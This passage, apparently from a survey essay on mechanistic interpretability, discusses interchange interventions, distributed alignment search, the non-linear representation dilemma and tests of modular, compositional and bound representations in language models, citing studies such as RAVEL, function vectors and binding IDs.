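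Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested several hypotheses at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, several hypotheses were partly accurate. Among those involving a partial sum, the most accurate was that the network had added the first two numbers, probably because it reads from left to right.

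The hypothesis that the site holds whatever determines the final total scored perfectly at every layer because it specifies no intermediate steps. A high IIA is therefore informative only if the hypothesis being tested could easily have failed.

Pîslar and colleagues address this by combining causal models, using different ones for different inputs. They measure a combination's strength by the share of inputs it assigns to a model with real intermediate steps. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single models explained at most about half of the inputs with perfect IIA, while two combinations explained 75% and 88%. When they lowered the required IIA to 0.8, single models and combinations did equally well.

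This approach can make a hypothesis look better than it is, because it uses the results to choose the inputs on which each model does well. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026) also divide the inputs by whether a hypothesis works on them, but as a check they then train a classifier to predict which group a new input will belong to. If the classifier succeeds, the division reflects something systematic.

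Their example shows how a wrong hypothesis can get a good score. They trained GPT-2 small to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, which is true if $o_3$ is true or if both $o_1$ and $o_2$ are. At one site, the hypothesis that the activations stand for the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. In the group of inputs where this hypothesis worked best, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was mostly false, so the final answer was usually the same as $o_3$. On those inputs, a site that holds only $o_3$ would look as if it held the final answer.

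This explanation roughly fits the score. Suppose the site holds only $o_3$, and each of the three facts is true half the time, independently. When the donor's $o_3$ is true, the swap makes the answer true, as predicted. When the donor's $o_3$ is false, the prediction is right only if $o_1 \wedge o_2$ has the same value in donor and recipient, which happens with probability $(1/4)^2 + (3/4)^2 = 5/8$. The expected IIA is therefore $1/2 + 1/2 \times 5/8 \approx 0.81$, even though the site lacks $o_1 \wedge o_2$.

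### Distributed alignment search

The definition above assigns each variable a group of activations, but a single activation often contributes to several variables, and then no grouping works. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions instead of individual neurons.

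Let $r$ and $d$ be the recipient's and donor's vectors at the chosen site. DAS rotates both into a new set of coordinates, swaps some of these, and rotates back. If $R$ is the rotation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest, the new vector is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I-D)\,R\,r + D\,R\,d\big]$$

$R$ is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles and that $R^{\top}R = I$. So $R^{\top}(I-D)R\,r = r - R^{\top}DR\,r$, and the formula becomes

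$$h' = r + R^{\top}DR\,(d-r) = r + A^{\top}A\,(d-r)$$

where $A$ contains just the rows of $R$ that belong to the swapped coordinates. The matrix $A^{\top}A$ keeps the part of $d-r$ that lies in the chosen subspace and removes everything else. If the subspace is the whole space, this is ordinary patching. If it is a single direction $a$ of length 1, the formula is $h' = r + [a\cdot(d-r)]\,a$.

An example from the DAS paper shows why the rotation matters. A tiny network reads two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons mixes them:

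$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. Its output is always correct, since the sum is about 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise.

Suppose the recipient is $p=0, q=1$ and the donor is $p=1, q=1$. Their vectors are $(-0.34, 0.94)$ and $(0.60, 1.28)$. If the network represents $p$ separately, swapping the donor's $p$ into the recipient should give $p=1, q=1$ and the answer "true".

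- Swapping the first neuron gives $(0.60, 0.94)$. The sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false".
- Swapping along the direction $a = (0.94, 0.34)$ works. The difference between the vectors is $(0.94, 0.34)$, its component along $a$ is 1, and the new vector is $(0.60, 1.28)$. The sum is 1.88, so the network answers "true".

The direction passes for all 16 combinations of recipient and donor. The neuron passes for 15, an IIA of 0.94, even though it mixes both inputs. Always answering "false" would pass for 12. An alignment can therefore be wrong and still score well, especially if most of the predicted answers are the same.

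Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network, so DAS learns it. The procedure samples recipients $x_r$ and donors $x_d$, uses the causal model to compute the answer after each swap, and adjusts $R$ to make the network's output agree:

$$\min_R \sum_{x_r,\,x_d} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathcal{N}_{\mathrm{swap}(R,\,x_d)}(x_r),\;\; \mathcal{H}_{S \leftarrow S(x_d)}(x_r)\Big)$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the network, and CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the network gives the desired answer a high probability. Training changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights fixed.

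The DAS paper tested this on a network trained for the matching-pairs task, with random vectors in place of shapes. For the hypothesis that the network computes whether each pair matches, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. These scores come from the data used to fit the rotations, so they don't measure how well the alignment would work on new data.

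Geiger and colleagues also found that a subspace can get a perfect score without representing what a researcher thinks it does. They trained a BERT model to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". They then learned a second rotation inside this subspace that let them swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. So the subspace held the identities of the two words, and the model could still work out the relation between them later. In the matching-pairs network, the same check gave about 0.5, which is chance, so that network seems to have represented the match itself.

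### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

In DAS, the researcher must choose how many coordinates to swap, and trying every number is impractical for a vector with thousands of them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns this number. It starts with soft boundaries, so that a coordinate can be partly swapped, and sharpens them during training until each coordinate is swapped either fully or not at all. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small controlled settings.

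Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly, so they could not tell from correct answers alone which one Alpaca used.

| Hypothesized intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
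|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two hypotheses did far better than the last two. Where the method found an alignment, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the vector.

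Researchers still use DAS. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies the single-direction version to grammar. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how models keep track of pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to addition in Llama.

### Fitting any network to any algorithm

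DAS searches for a map that makes the network agree with the hypothesis, so the search itself might create the agreement. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how far this can go. DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Any map will do as long as one can undo it. They prove that if researchers may use any such map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

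- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

None of these conditions is very demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

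Roughly, the result holds because a flexible map can itself produce the output the test requires. Suppose a network adds three numbers in one step and never computes $a+b$. Its hidden state still determines the whole input, so the map can put the information about 5 + 1 + 7 into the coordinates to be copied, and the information about 2 + 3 + 4 into those that stay. No ordinary input produces this combination of coordinates, so the map can translate it back into a hidden state that makes the network output 10, which is (5 + 1) + 4. The swap then passes the test, although the network has no intermediate sum to copy.

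The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. On the matching-pairs task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, a difference that would normally suggest where the network represents each match. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so this difference disappeared. Flexible maps also reached more than 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

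Sutter and colleagues got similar results on the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so they don't meet the fifth condition, and this result goes beyond what the theorem covers. On the matching-pairs task, however, IIA for the hypothesis that the network first copies the first object stayed near 50% with every map. They attribute this to a map that was too small.

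Because of this, the claim that a network implements an algorithm means very little unless the researcher also says what kinds of map she allowed.

### Restricting the map and checking what it learned

The obvious restriction is to allow only rotations, as DAS does. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. In the largest Pythia model, flexible maps scored nearly perfectly from the start of training, while rotations improved roughly as the model learned the task. They say this makes it tempting to favour linear maps, but that they can't formally justify doing so. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Similarly, the DAS paper found that in networks with random weights, IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when it was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Alpaca's vectors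 have 4,096 numbers, so the rotation alone has 16.8 million parameters to fit.

Restricting the map to a rotation also means it can miss information stored along curves. Models may store some information this way, as Sarfati and colleagues found for the mean and spread of a list of numbers. A low DAS score is therefore not good evidence that the variable is absent.

I think the better reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to fit it. -->

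## What would make a representation modular and compositional

Each subspace found by distributed alignment search represents one variable. The claim that a model's representation of a situation has parts is about how several variables relate to each other. Testing it means checking whether the cup's colour can change while the key's material stays the same, and whether a colour taken from one text works together with a material taken from another. A high score for a single variable, even on new cases, doesn't establish either.

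### Five properties

Suppose the stories about Anna differ only in the colour of the cup and the material of the key. Researchers might then claim any of the following about a model that reads them:

- The colour is decodable from some activations, so a probe can read it from them.
- The colour is localized at a site. Patching that site changes the model's answers about the colour, and patching other sites doesn't.
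- The representation is modular. An intervention can change the colour without changing any answer that doesn't depend on the colour.
- The representation is compositional. An experimenter can take parts from separate runs and combine them into a new whole, which the model then uses correctly.
- The model's abilities are systematic. If it can represent one situation, it can also represent others that rearrange the same parts, such as a cup on a book and a book on a cup.

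Modularity can be written as an equation. Let $h(c,m)$ be the activations on a story with colour $c$ and material $m$. The colour is a separate part if some operation, $\mathrm{swap}$, satisfies

$$\mathrm{answer}_q\Big(\mathrm{swap}\big(h(c,m),\,h(c',m')\big)\Big) = \mathrm{answer}_q(c',m)$$

for all colours, all materials and every question $q$. The right-hand side is the correct answer for a story with the donor's colour and the recipient's material.

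A site can satisfy the first two definitions without being modular. If one vector stores colour and material in an inseparable code, a probe can read both from it and a patch can change both, but no swap changes only one. Compositionality requires more than modularity because the recipient may supply neither part, and two edits that each work alone could interfere when added together. Systematicity is about what a system can do, so researchers can test it without looking at activations.

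### From systematic thought to structured representations

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone who learned that way could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but real speakers don't have gaps like this. The best explanation for such systematic abilities, they argued, is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

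They also needed each part to mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, and they called this the principle of compositionality. "Brown" satisfies it in "brown cow", since a brown cow is brown and is a cow. The idiom "kicked the bucket" violates it, since it means "died".

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network (one made of simple interconnected units), except perhaps in the sense that such a network could implement a system of structured symbols. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that this argument assumes networks lack structured representations, although researchers had often tried to build them in. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematic thought is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing structured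 symbols is not an alternative to them.

This dispute was about the best theory of human thought. Researchers can look inside a language model for the parts. They have reason to look even when the model's behaviour is perfectly systematic, because a representation can lack parts even if its content has them. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a system with indivisible features such as "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient", which together represent John loving the girl. Having these features doesn't imply having "John-patient" or "the-girl-agent". But a network could happen to have all four. It could then represent both John loving the girl and the girl loving John, without any part that stands for John in both.

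### RAVEL: change one attribute, leave the others alone

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned modularity into a benchmark for methods that search for subspaces or other features. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For a city these are country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. Suppose a method proposes a subspace for continent. The test copies the contents of that subspace from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" into two runs about Paris:

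- After "Paris is in the continent of", the model should now answer "Asia".
- After "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

The success rate on prompts of the first type is called Cause. The success rate on prompts of the second type, averaged over the other attributes, is called Iso, for isolation. The overall score is

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso})$$

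Either demand is easy to meet on its own. Copying the whole vector can transfer the continent, but it also transfers the language. A patch with no effect passes every Iso test and fails every Cause test, so it scores about 50% by this formula.

That makes the results on Llama2-7B look modest. The best method, a version of distributed alignment search that Huang and colleagues trained on both demands at once, scored 60.1% on entities it hadn't seen in training and 65.6% on new prompts. The ordinary version, trained only to change the target attribute, scored 56.5% and 57.3%, and copying the whole vector scored about 40%. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so the average can hide a tradeoff between them.

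Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. The best method could separate continent from language, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model rather than in any one method. Correlations in the training data might explain the trouble with country and language, since a city's country usually determines its language. They are a weaker explanation for latitude and longitude, which are only weakly correlated but are both expressed as numbers. The experiments patched only the last token of each name, so the attributes might also be easier to separate elsewhere in the network.

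The Iso score penalizes some correct inferences. A city's country determines its continent, so if a splice changes Paris's country to Japan, the model should then place Paris in Asia. The benchmark counts this as a failure. A fair test of modularity should therefore allow changes that follow from the new value. The cup and the key avoid this problem, since any colour is compatible with any material.

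### The argument from a splice to separable parts

The inference from splicing experiments to modular, compositional representations can now be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The splice changes one part of the represented situation and no other, apart from what follows from the change.
2. The model then answers as the combined situation requires, across many questions.
3. It reaches these answers by the computation it ordinarily uses.
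4. An arbitrary fit between the network and the hypothesis would not do as well.

Therefore, the model represents the situation with parts that are separable and recombinable.

Suppose a spliced model answers that the cup is blue and the key is brass. If its answers also put the key in another room, the splice brought in more of the donor story than the cup's colour. If it answers "blue" when asked about the colour but "no" when asked whether the cup matches a blue saucer, the splice may only have made the word "blue" more likely. Asking many varied questions can reveal both problems.

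Two problems can remain even when all the model's answers are correct. The intervention might set off a computation that no ordinary story would, and then the result would be little evidence of how the model reads stories. Or the experimenter might have used a map so flexible that it would have worked on almost any network, which Sutter and colleagues showed is possible. The argument needs all four premises, and most experiments test only some of them.

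### A lookup table and a joint code

Two invented codes show what the argument excludes. Both use a list of four numbers, one for each complete situation:

$$h = (\text{red-brass},\ \text{red-steel},\ \text{blue-brass},\ \text{blue-steel})$$

The first code is a lookup table in which the entry for the current situation is 1 and the others are 0. Later layers find the largest entry and give the answers stored for that situation. This model answers every question correctly, and a probe can read the colour perfectly by adding the two blue entries. Its abilities are also systematic, provided the table has answers stored for every situation.

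Now take the red-brass story as the recipient, $r=(1,0,0,0)$, and the blue-steel story as the donor, $d=(0,0,0,1)$. The direction that separates blue from red is $a=\tfrac12(-1,-1,1,1)$. Swapping along it, as distributed alignment search would, gives

$$h' = r + [a\cdot(d-r)]\,a = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$$

The model's real state for a blue cup and a brass key is $(0,0,1,0)$. Three entries tie for largest in the spliced state, so the table doesn't return a definite answer.

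However, suppose that later layers add up entries instead of finding the largest. The two blue entries sum to 1 and the two red ones to 0, while the brass entries sum to 1 and the steel ones to 0. This model outputs "blue" and "brass", so the same four activations now count as modular. Modularity therefore depends on both the activations and how later layers use them.

A flexible enough map could make the splice work even in the lookup table by writing in $(0,0,1,0)$. The model would answer perfectly, but the map would have done the recombining. This is why the argument needs its fourth premise.

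The second code is a joint code, in which the four numbers are probabilities. A story says that Anna bought one of two sets, either a red cup with a brass key or a blue cup with a steel key. If both are equally likely, the correct state is $(0.5, 0, 0, 0.5)$. A donor story says that the cup is blue but leaves the key's material open, which gives $(0, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$. Swapping along the colour direction gives

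$$h' = (0.25,\,-0.25,\,0.25,\,0.75)$$

One of these "probabilities" is negative, so they can't represent a belief. A reader of the first story who learned that the cup is blue would conclude that the key is steel and move to $(0,0,0,1)$. The swap misses this inference because it copies only the colour, and the link between colour and material isn't part of either one alone.

The joint code is still more accurate. Separate records for colour and material would each assign a probability of 0.5 to both options. Combined, they would give every pair a probability of 0.25, including the two pairs that the story rules out. A failed splice can therefore mean that the model has represented the situation well, but in a form that can't be separated into colour and material.

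### Joint and factored representations

It takes three numbers to specify a joint code for two colours and two materials, since the four probabilities must sum to one. Separate records take only two. This saving grows quickly with the number of parts, and Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers take advantage of it. If a source of text has $N$ hidden factors and factor $n$ has a state space with $d_n$ dimensions, then

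$$\text{joint: } \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n\Big) - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } \sum_{n=1}^{N}(d_n-1)$$

A joint representation tracks every combination of the factors' hidden states, while a factored one tracks each factor separately, in a subspace orthogonal to the others. For five factors with three dimensions each, the joint representation needs $3^5-1=242$ dimensions and the factored one needs $5\times 2=10$.

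The factored version loses nothing if each token updates the belief about each factor separately. In the notation used earlier for Bayesian belief states, the update matrix must split into one matrix per factor:

$$T^{(x)} = T^{(x)}_1 \otimes T^{(x)}_2 \otimes \cdots \otimes T^{(x)}_N$$

The symbol $\otimes$ here means that the joint update applies the separate updates in parallel, so beliefs that start out independent stay independent. The factors may still influence each other, but only through the source's visible output.

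Shai and colleagues built a source from five such factors. At each step, every factor emitted one of three or four hidden symbols, and the source merged the five symbols into one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only the merged tokens, with no indication that each one combined five symbols.

Before training, capturing 95% of the variation in the model's activations took about 100 dimensions. After training it took 11, close to the 10 expected for a factored representation and far from the 135 expected for a joint one. The model's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few to hold all 242 joint dimensions, but models with 480 dimensions behaved similarly. The directions for different factors also became nearly perpendicular during training. When the researchers varied one factor at a time, the dimensions used by each factor added up to 14, and all five factors together used 12.

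The same pattern appeared when the factors formed a chain, with each factor depending on the symbols emitted by those before it. This matters because the parts of real situations are rarely independent. However, such a chain still satisfies the splitting condition.

To break the condition, the researchers sometimes replaced the token with a random one. In the cup and key example, suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the model reads "blue, steel", but half the time the text is replaced by one of the four combinations at random. The correct probability of blue-steel is then 0.625, and each of the others has 0.125. Blue and steel each have a probability of 0.75 on their own. Multiplying these gives 0.56, which is too low because the text is either reliable about both objects or about neither.

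With this noise, the models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions at first, within a few hundred training steps. They stayed at about 10 when there was little noise, even though this representation made them somewhat less accurate. With more noise, they gradually used more dimensions and recovered the lost information. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. They also found that two older types of network, both recurrent, learned to factor, but the dimension counts became less clear-cut as the networks grew wider.

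These experiments give a reason to expect separable parts, because they show that small transformers store independent factors in separate places. But they measured activations without altering them, so they don't show that a researcher could replace one factor and get the right predictions for the new combination. Language models also learn from text whose hidden factors nobody knows, so researchers can't work out in advance how many dimensions to expect.

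### Function vectors

The first experiments on adding parts together used tasks. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts containing several examples of a task, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings. In GPT-J, they found 10 attention heads that carried much of the information about which task the examples showed. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, then summed the averages to form a "function vector". When they added this vector to a prompt with no examples, accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

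They then tried to make vectors for new tasks. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to give the capital of the first. If the choice of item and the operation on it contribute separately to the vector, then

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

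The subtraction removes "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". The accuracies for GPT-J show that this worked for some tasks only:

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from examples of the task | Vector assembled from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Name the country's capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
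| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Translate into French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Opposite | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

For capitals, the assembled vector outperformed both the directly extracted vector and the ordinary ten-example prompt, but for French it almost always failed. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work when the model uses different mechanisms to choose a word and to transform it. The table also shows that a model can behave systematically on a task even when the vectors for it don't compose well. The model could often put the last word into the past tense when it saw examples, but the assembled vector rarely made it do so.

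### Code generation: function, language and strategy

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested a more demanding form of composition. They asked whether a model that writes code has separate representations of what a program should compute, the programming language, and the strategy, which here meant iteration or recursion. Their hypothesis is that the model's stored state $Z$ is approximately a sum:

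$$Z(f,\lambda,s) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s)$$

$f$ is the function, $\lambda$ the language, $s$ the strategy, and $Z_0$ whatever all the tasks share. If the formula holds, subtracting the state for one function from the state for another cancels everything except the function:

$$Z(\text{multiply},\lambda,s) - Z(\text{add},\lambda,s) \approx Z_F(\text{multiply}) - Z_F(\text{add})$$

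The language doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the difference between "multiply the digits" and "add the digits" should be the same in Haskell as in Rust.

To test this, the researchers needed a place where the model stores the task. Each prompt described a program and ended with the same formatting instruction. After the model read the whole prompt, they blocked its attention to the description, so it had to write the program from the keys and values stored at the shared ending. They screened 26 models this way on 31 tasks in 10 programming languages. The models best at coding could still write many correct programs.

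They estimated each edit by averaging differences between such stored states, usually leaving out the language of the recipient prompt. The edits are therefore a form of steering, not splicing. Here is how the three tests work for a program that should multiply digits in Rust:

| Test | The prompt specifies | The researchers add |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Add the digits, in Rust | The difference between multiplying and adding |
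| Installation | Rust, but no function | The difference between multiplying and no stated function |
| Composition | Neither function nor language | One edit for multiplying and another for Rust |

Composition is the strictest of these, since the prompt supplies neither part and no donor run needs to contain the combination.

Christensen and colleagues ran the tests on the three transformer-based models that did best in screening (Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B) and on RWKV-7, a recurrent network. Pythia-6.9B, an older model without extensive training on code, served as a control. They used four functions on the digits of a number and counted a trial as a success only if the program passed all six unit tests. They excluded Python as a recipient because the models write Python by default. Each test had 36 trials, or 72 if it involved strategy.

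Edits estimated from other languages usually recovered most of the effect of edits estimated in the recipient's own language. Combining a function with a language also worked well, but success fell substantially when the researchers added strategy as a third factor. The edits had no comparable effect in Pythia. The researchers compared the results with control edits, including random directions of the same size and edits towards a wrong value.

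In a related experiment, researchers estimated an edit for a modification, such as doubling the result or squaring each digit, without using the recipient's function, language or wording. Adding the edit produced the correct modified program in 111 of 160 trials for RWKV-7, 88 for Qwen, and 71 and 48 for the smaller and larger Gemma models. Random edits, edits for the wrong modification and unedited runs never produced it.

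In another experiment, they took the stored state from a run that had read a single program and copied it into a prompt with no program in it and an instruction to use a different language. When the original state worked, the copy led to a correct program 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

This last experiment also shows a disadvantage of averaging. One invented function sums a number's digits and then adds the number of digits. In Gemma-4-31B, copying the state from a single run gave the correct program in 42 of 50 trials. Copying a state averaged over runs gave a program for the common digit sum, without the unusual second step, in all ten target languages.

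The additive formula is only approximate. When the researchers transferred a strategy from Haskell to Java, the model sometimes wrote Java in a Haskell-like style that it didn't use when they asked for the same strategy in words. They suggest adding a correction that depends on both strategy and language, $\delta Z_S(s,\lambda)$, which makes sense because the natural way to iterate depends on the language's features. This interaction may also help explain why combining all three factors is so hard.

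The study supports the argument from splices to parts with strong evidence against an arbitrary fit. The edits are plain averages of differences, with no learned map that could do the recombining, and they work in languages left out of the averages. Transport is also direct evidence that a function can change while the language stays the same. But the study covers a narrow range of questions, since all the main tests involve one of four simple programs about digits. The donor and recipient prompts also used the same wording, although most of the effect remained when the researchers paraphrased them.

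It is less clear whether the models used their ordinary computation. When Gemma-4-31B could attend to an example program and was asked to write the same function, it copied the program exactly in 39 of 40 trials. When attention to the example was blocked, the model never copied the program exactly but still wrote a correct one in 31 of 40 trials. So the model can work from the stored state, but it normally attends to the text when it can.

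Not every model keeps a usable state in the same place. The same edits mostly failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. They were too weak to override the description when the model still had access to it, and without that access the model's coding got much worse. Christensen and colleagues note that such a model might still have reusable parts elsewhere.

They made the same point with two small transformers trained on an artificial version of the problem. Each training sequence followed one of three statistical rules, which represented functions, and used the tokens of one of eight artificial languages. Runs of blank tokens represented the shared ending. In one model, each position could attend only to itself and the seven before it, while in the other it could attend to everything earlier. Both models' average next-token losses were within 0.001 nats of the best possible.

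With four blanks at the end of the prompt, composition succeeded in 99% of trials for the model with limited attention and 9% for the other, although the two were equally accurate without intervention. The likely reason is that the first model had to pass task information forward from position to position, while the second could attend directly to the original tokens. Even when the second model's prompt specified the right task, its success rate fell to 8% once the researchers blocked attention to the description, which indicates that it stored almost nothing about the task at the blanks. The edits therefore had almost nothing to change there, and their failure doesn't show whether the model represents rule and language separately elsewhere.

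## Spliced situations: which object has which property

The coding experiments combined one function with one programming language in each program. A story usually mentions several objects and properties, so a model that reads it also needs binding, which means keeping track of which property belongs to which object. A list of red, blue, cup and saucer fits both a red cup on a blue saucer and a blue cup on a red saucer. A splice meant to make the cup blue therefore has to bring in the colour and attach it to the cup.

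### Emptying two beakers

Li and colleagues tested this in their early splice, using texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Each text starts with a list such as "the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 3 red", then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. They fine-tuned two small pretrained models, BART-base (139 million parameters) and T5-base (220 million), to write the next instruction.

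Both models have an encoder, which turns the text into vectors, and a decoder, which reads those vectors and writes the continuation. The encoder has no mask, so the vectors for the words "the second beaker has 3 red" can reflect a later instruction that empties the second beaker. Probes suggested that they do, since a beaker's final contents were easiest to read from the words that first described it and hardly readable from the words about other beakers.

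The splice had four steps:

1. Write the same list of beakers twice. Add an instruction that drains the first beaker to one copy, and an instruction that drains the second beaker to the other.
2. Run the encoder on both texts.
3. In the encoding of the first text, overwrite the vectors for the words "the second beaker has 3 red" with those from the second text.
4. Let the decoder write the next instruction.

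The overwritten words are the same in both texts, and the only instruction in the recipient text is to drain the first beaker. The information that the second beaker is empty can therefore reach the decoder only through the copied vectors.

To check whether it did, Li and colleagues used a continuation test. An empty beaker has nothing to drain, pour or mix, so if a model treats both beakers as empty, its continuations should not include any of these actions on either one. They generated the instructions for this experiment from templates and fine-tuned the models on them, so that a program could score the continuations. The table gives the percentage of acceptable continuations.

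| Encoding given to the decoder | First beaker empty (BART / T5) | Second beaker empty (BART / T5) | Both empty (BART / T5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 | 20.4 / 37.9 |
| Second text | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 | 16.1 / 29.1 |
| Spliced | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 | 57.7 / 75.4 |

Continuations from the spliced state fit a situation in which both beakers are empty far more often than those from either ordinary state, though neither text describes that situation. The rate is still well below 100%, but even the ordinary states lead to an impossible instruction about their own empty beaker 4% to 13% of the time. If a model avoided each empty beaker independently at these ordinary rates, about 81% of T5's continuations and 84% of BART's would fit both. T5 comes close to this rough ceiling, but BART doesn't, mainly because it often uses the second beaker, whose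 emptiness came from the donor. A text that describes draining both beakers would provide a better comparison, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

The experiment is good evidence that parts from two runs can work together, but only for one property, whether a beaker is empty. A model can pass the test by avoiding two beakers, and "empty" may be an easy value to induce. When a probe on BART got a beaker's contents wrong, it predicted "empty" 63% of the time. Changing a beaker from red to green and asking for its colour would be a more convincing test. The pattern of storing information by beaker also didn't fully carry over to the text-adventure games, where a probe could read an object's state almost as well from mentions of a different object.

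### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding in larger models that read from left to right, mainly the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives.

They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. The activations at "Alice" contain the name and tag 0, those at "France" contain the country and tag 0, and Bob and Thailand both get tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with the same tag as Bob. Two predictions follow from this hypothesis.

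The first is factorizability, which means that each name or country can be replaced separately. Suppose a donor text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. The experimenter copies the activations at "Italy", in all layers, over those at "France". The copied activations should contain Italy and tag 0 but nothing relevant about Carol, so the model should now place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. The results matched this pattern. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country, the model gave the new country for the new name, and its predictions for the old name were spread almost evenly over the candidates.

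The second prediction, position independence, is that a model using the tags to match names to countries should give the same answers wherever in the text the activations appear to be. The models Feng and Steinhardt studied add position information inside the attention computation, which let the researchers change a word's apparent position without changing its activations. When they gradually moved the two names until they had swapped places, the answers hardly changed. When they did the same with the countries, the answers shifted slightly toward whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about.

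### Reversing the answers

If tags are vectors that the model simply adds, then

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ stands for the activations of entity $e$ with tag $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ for those of attribute $a$. The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the two halves of the tag. Nobody can observe them directly, but averaging over many texts gives the difference $\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding it to the activations at "France" should change the tag and keep the country:

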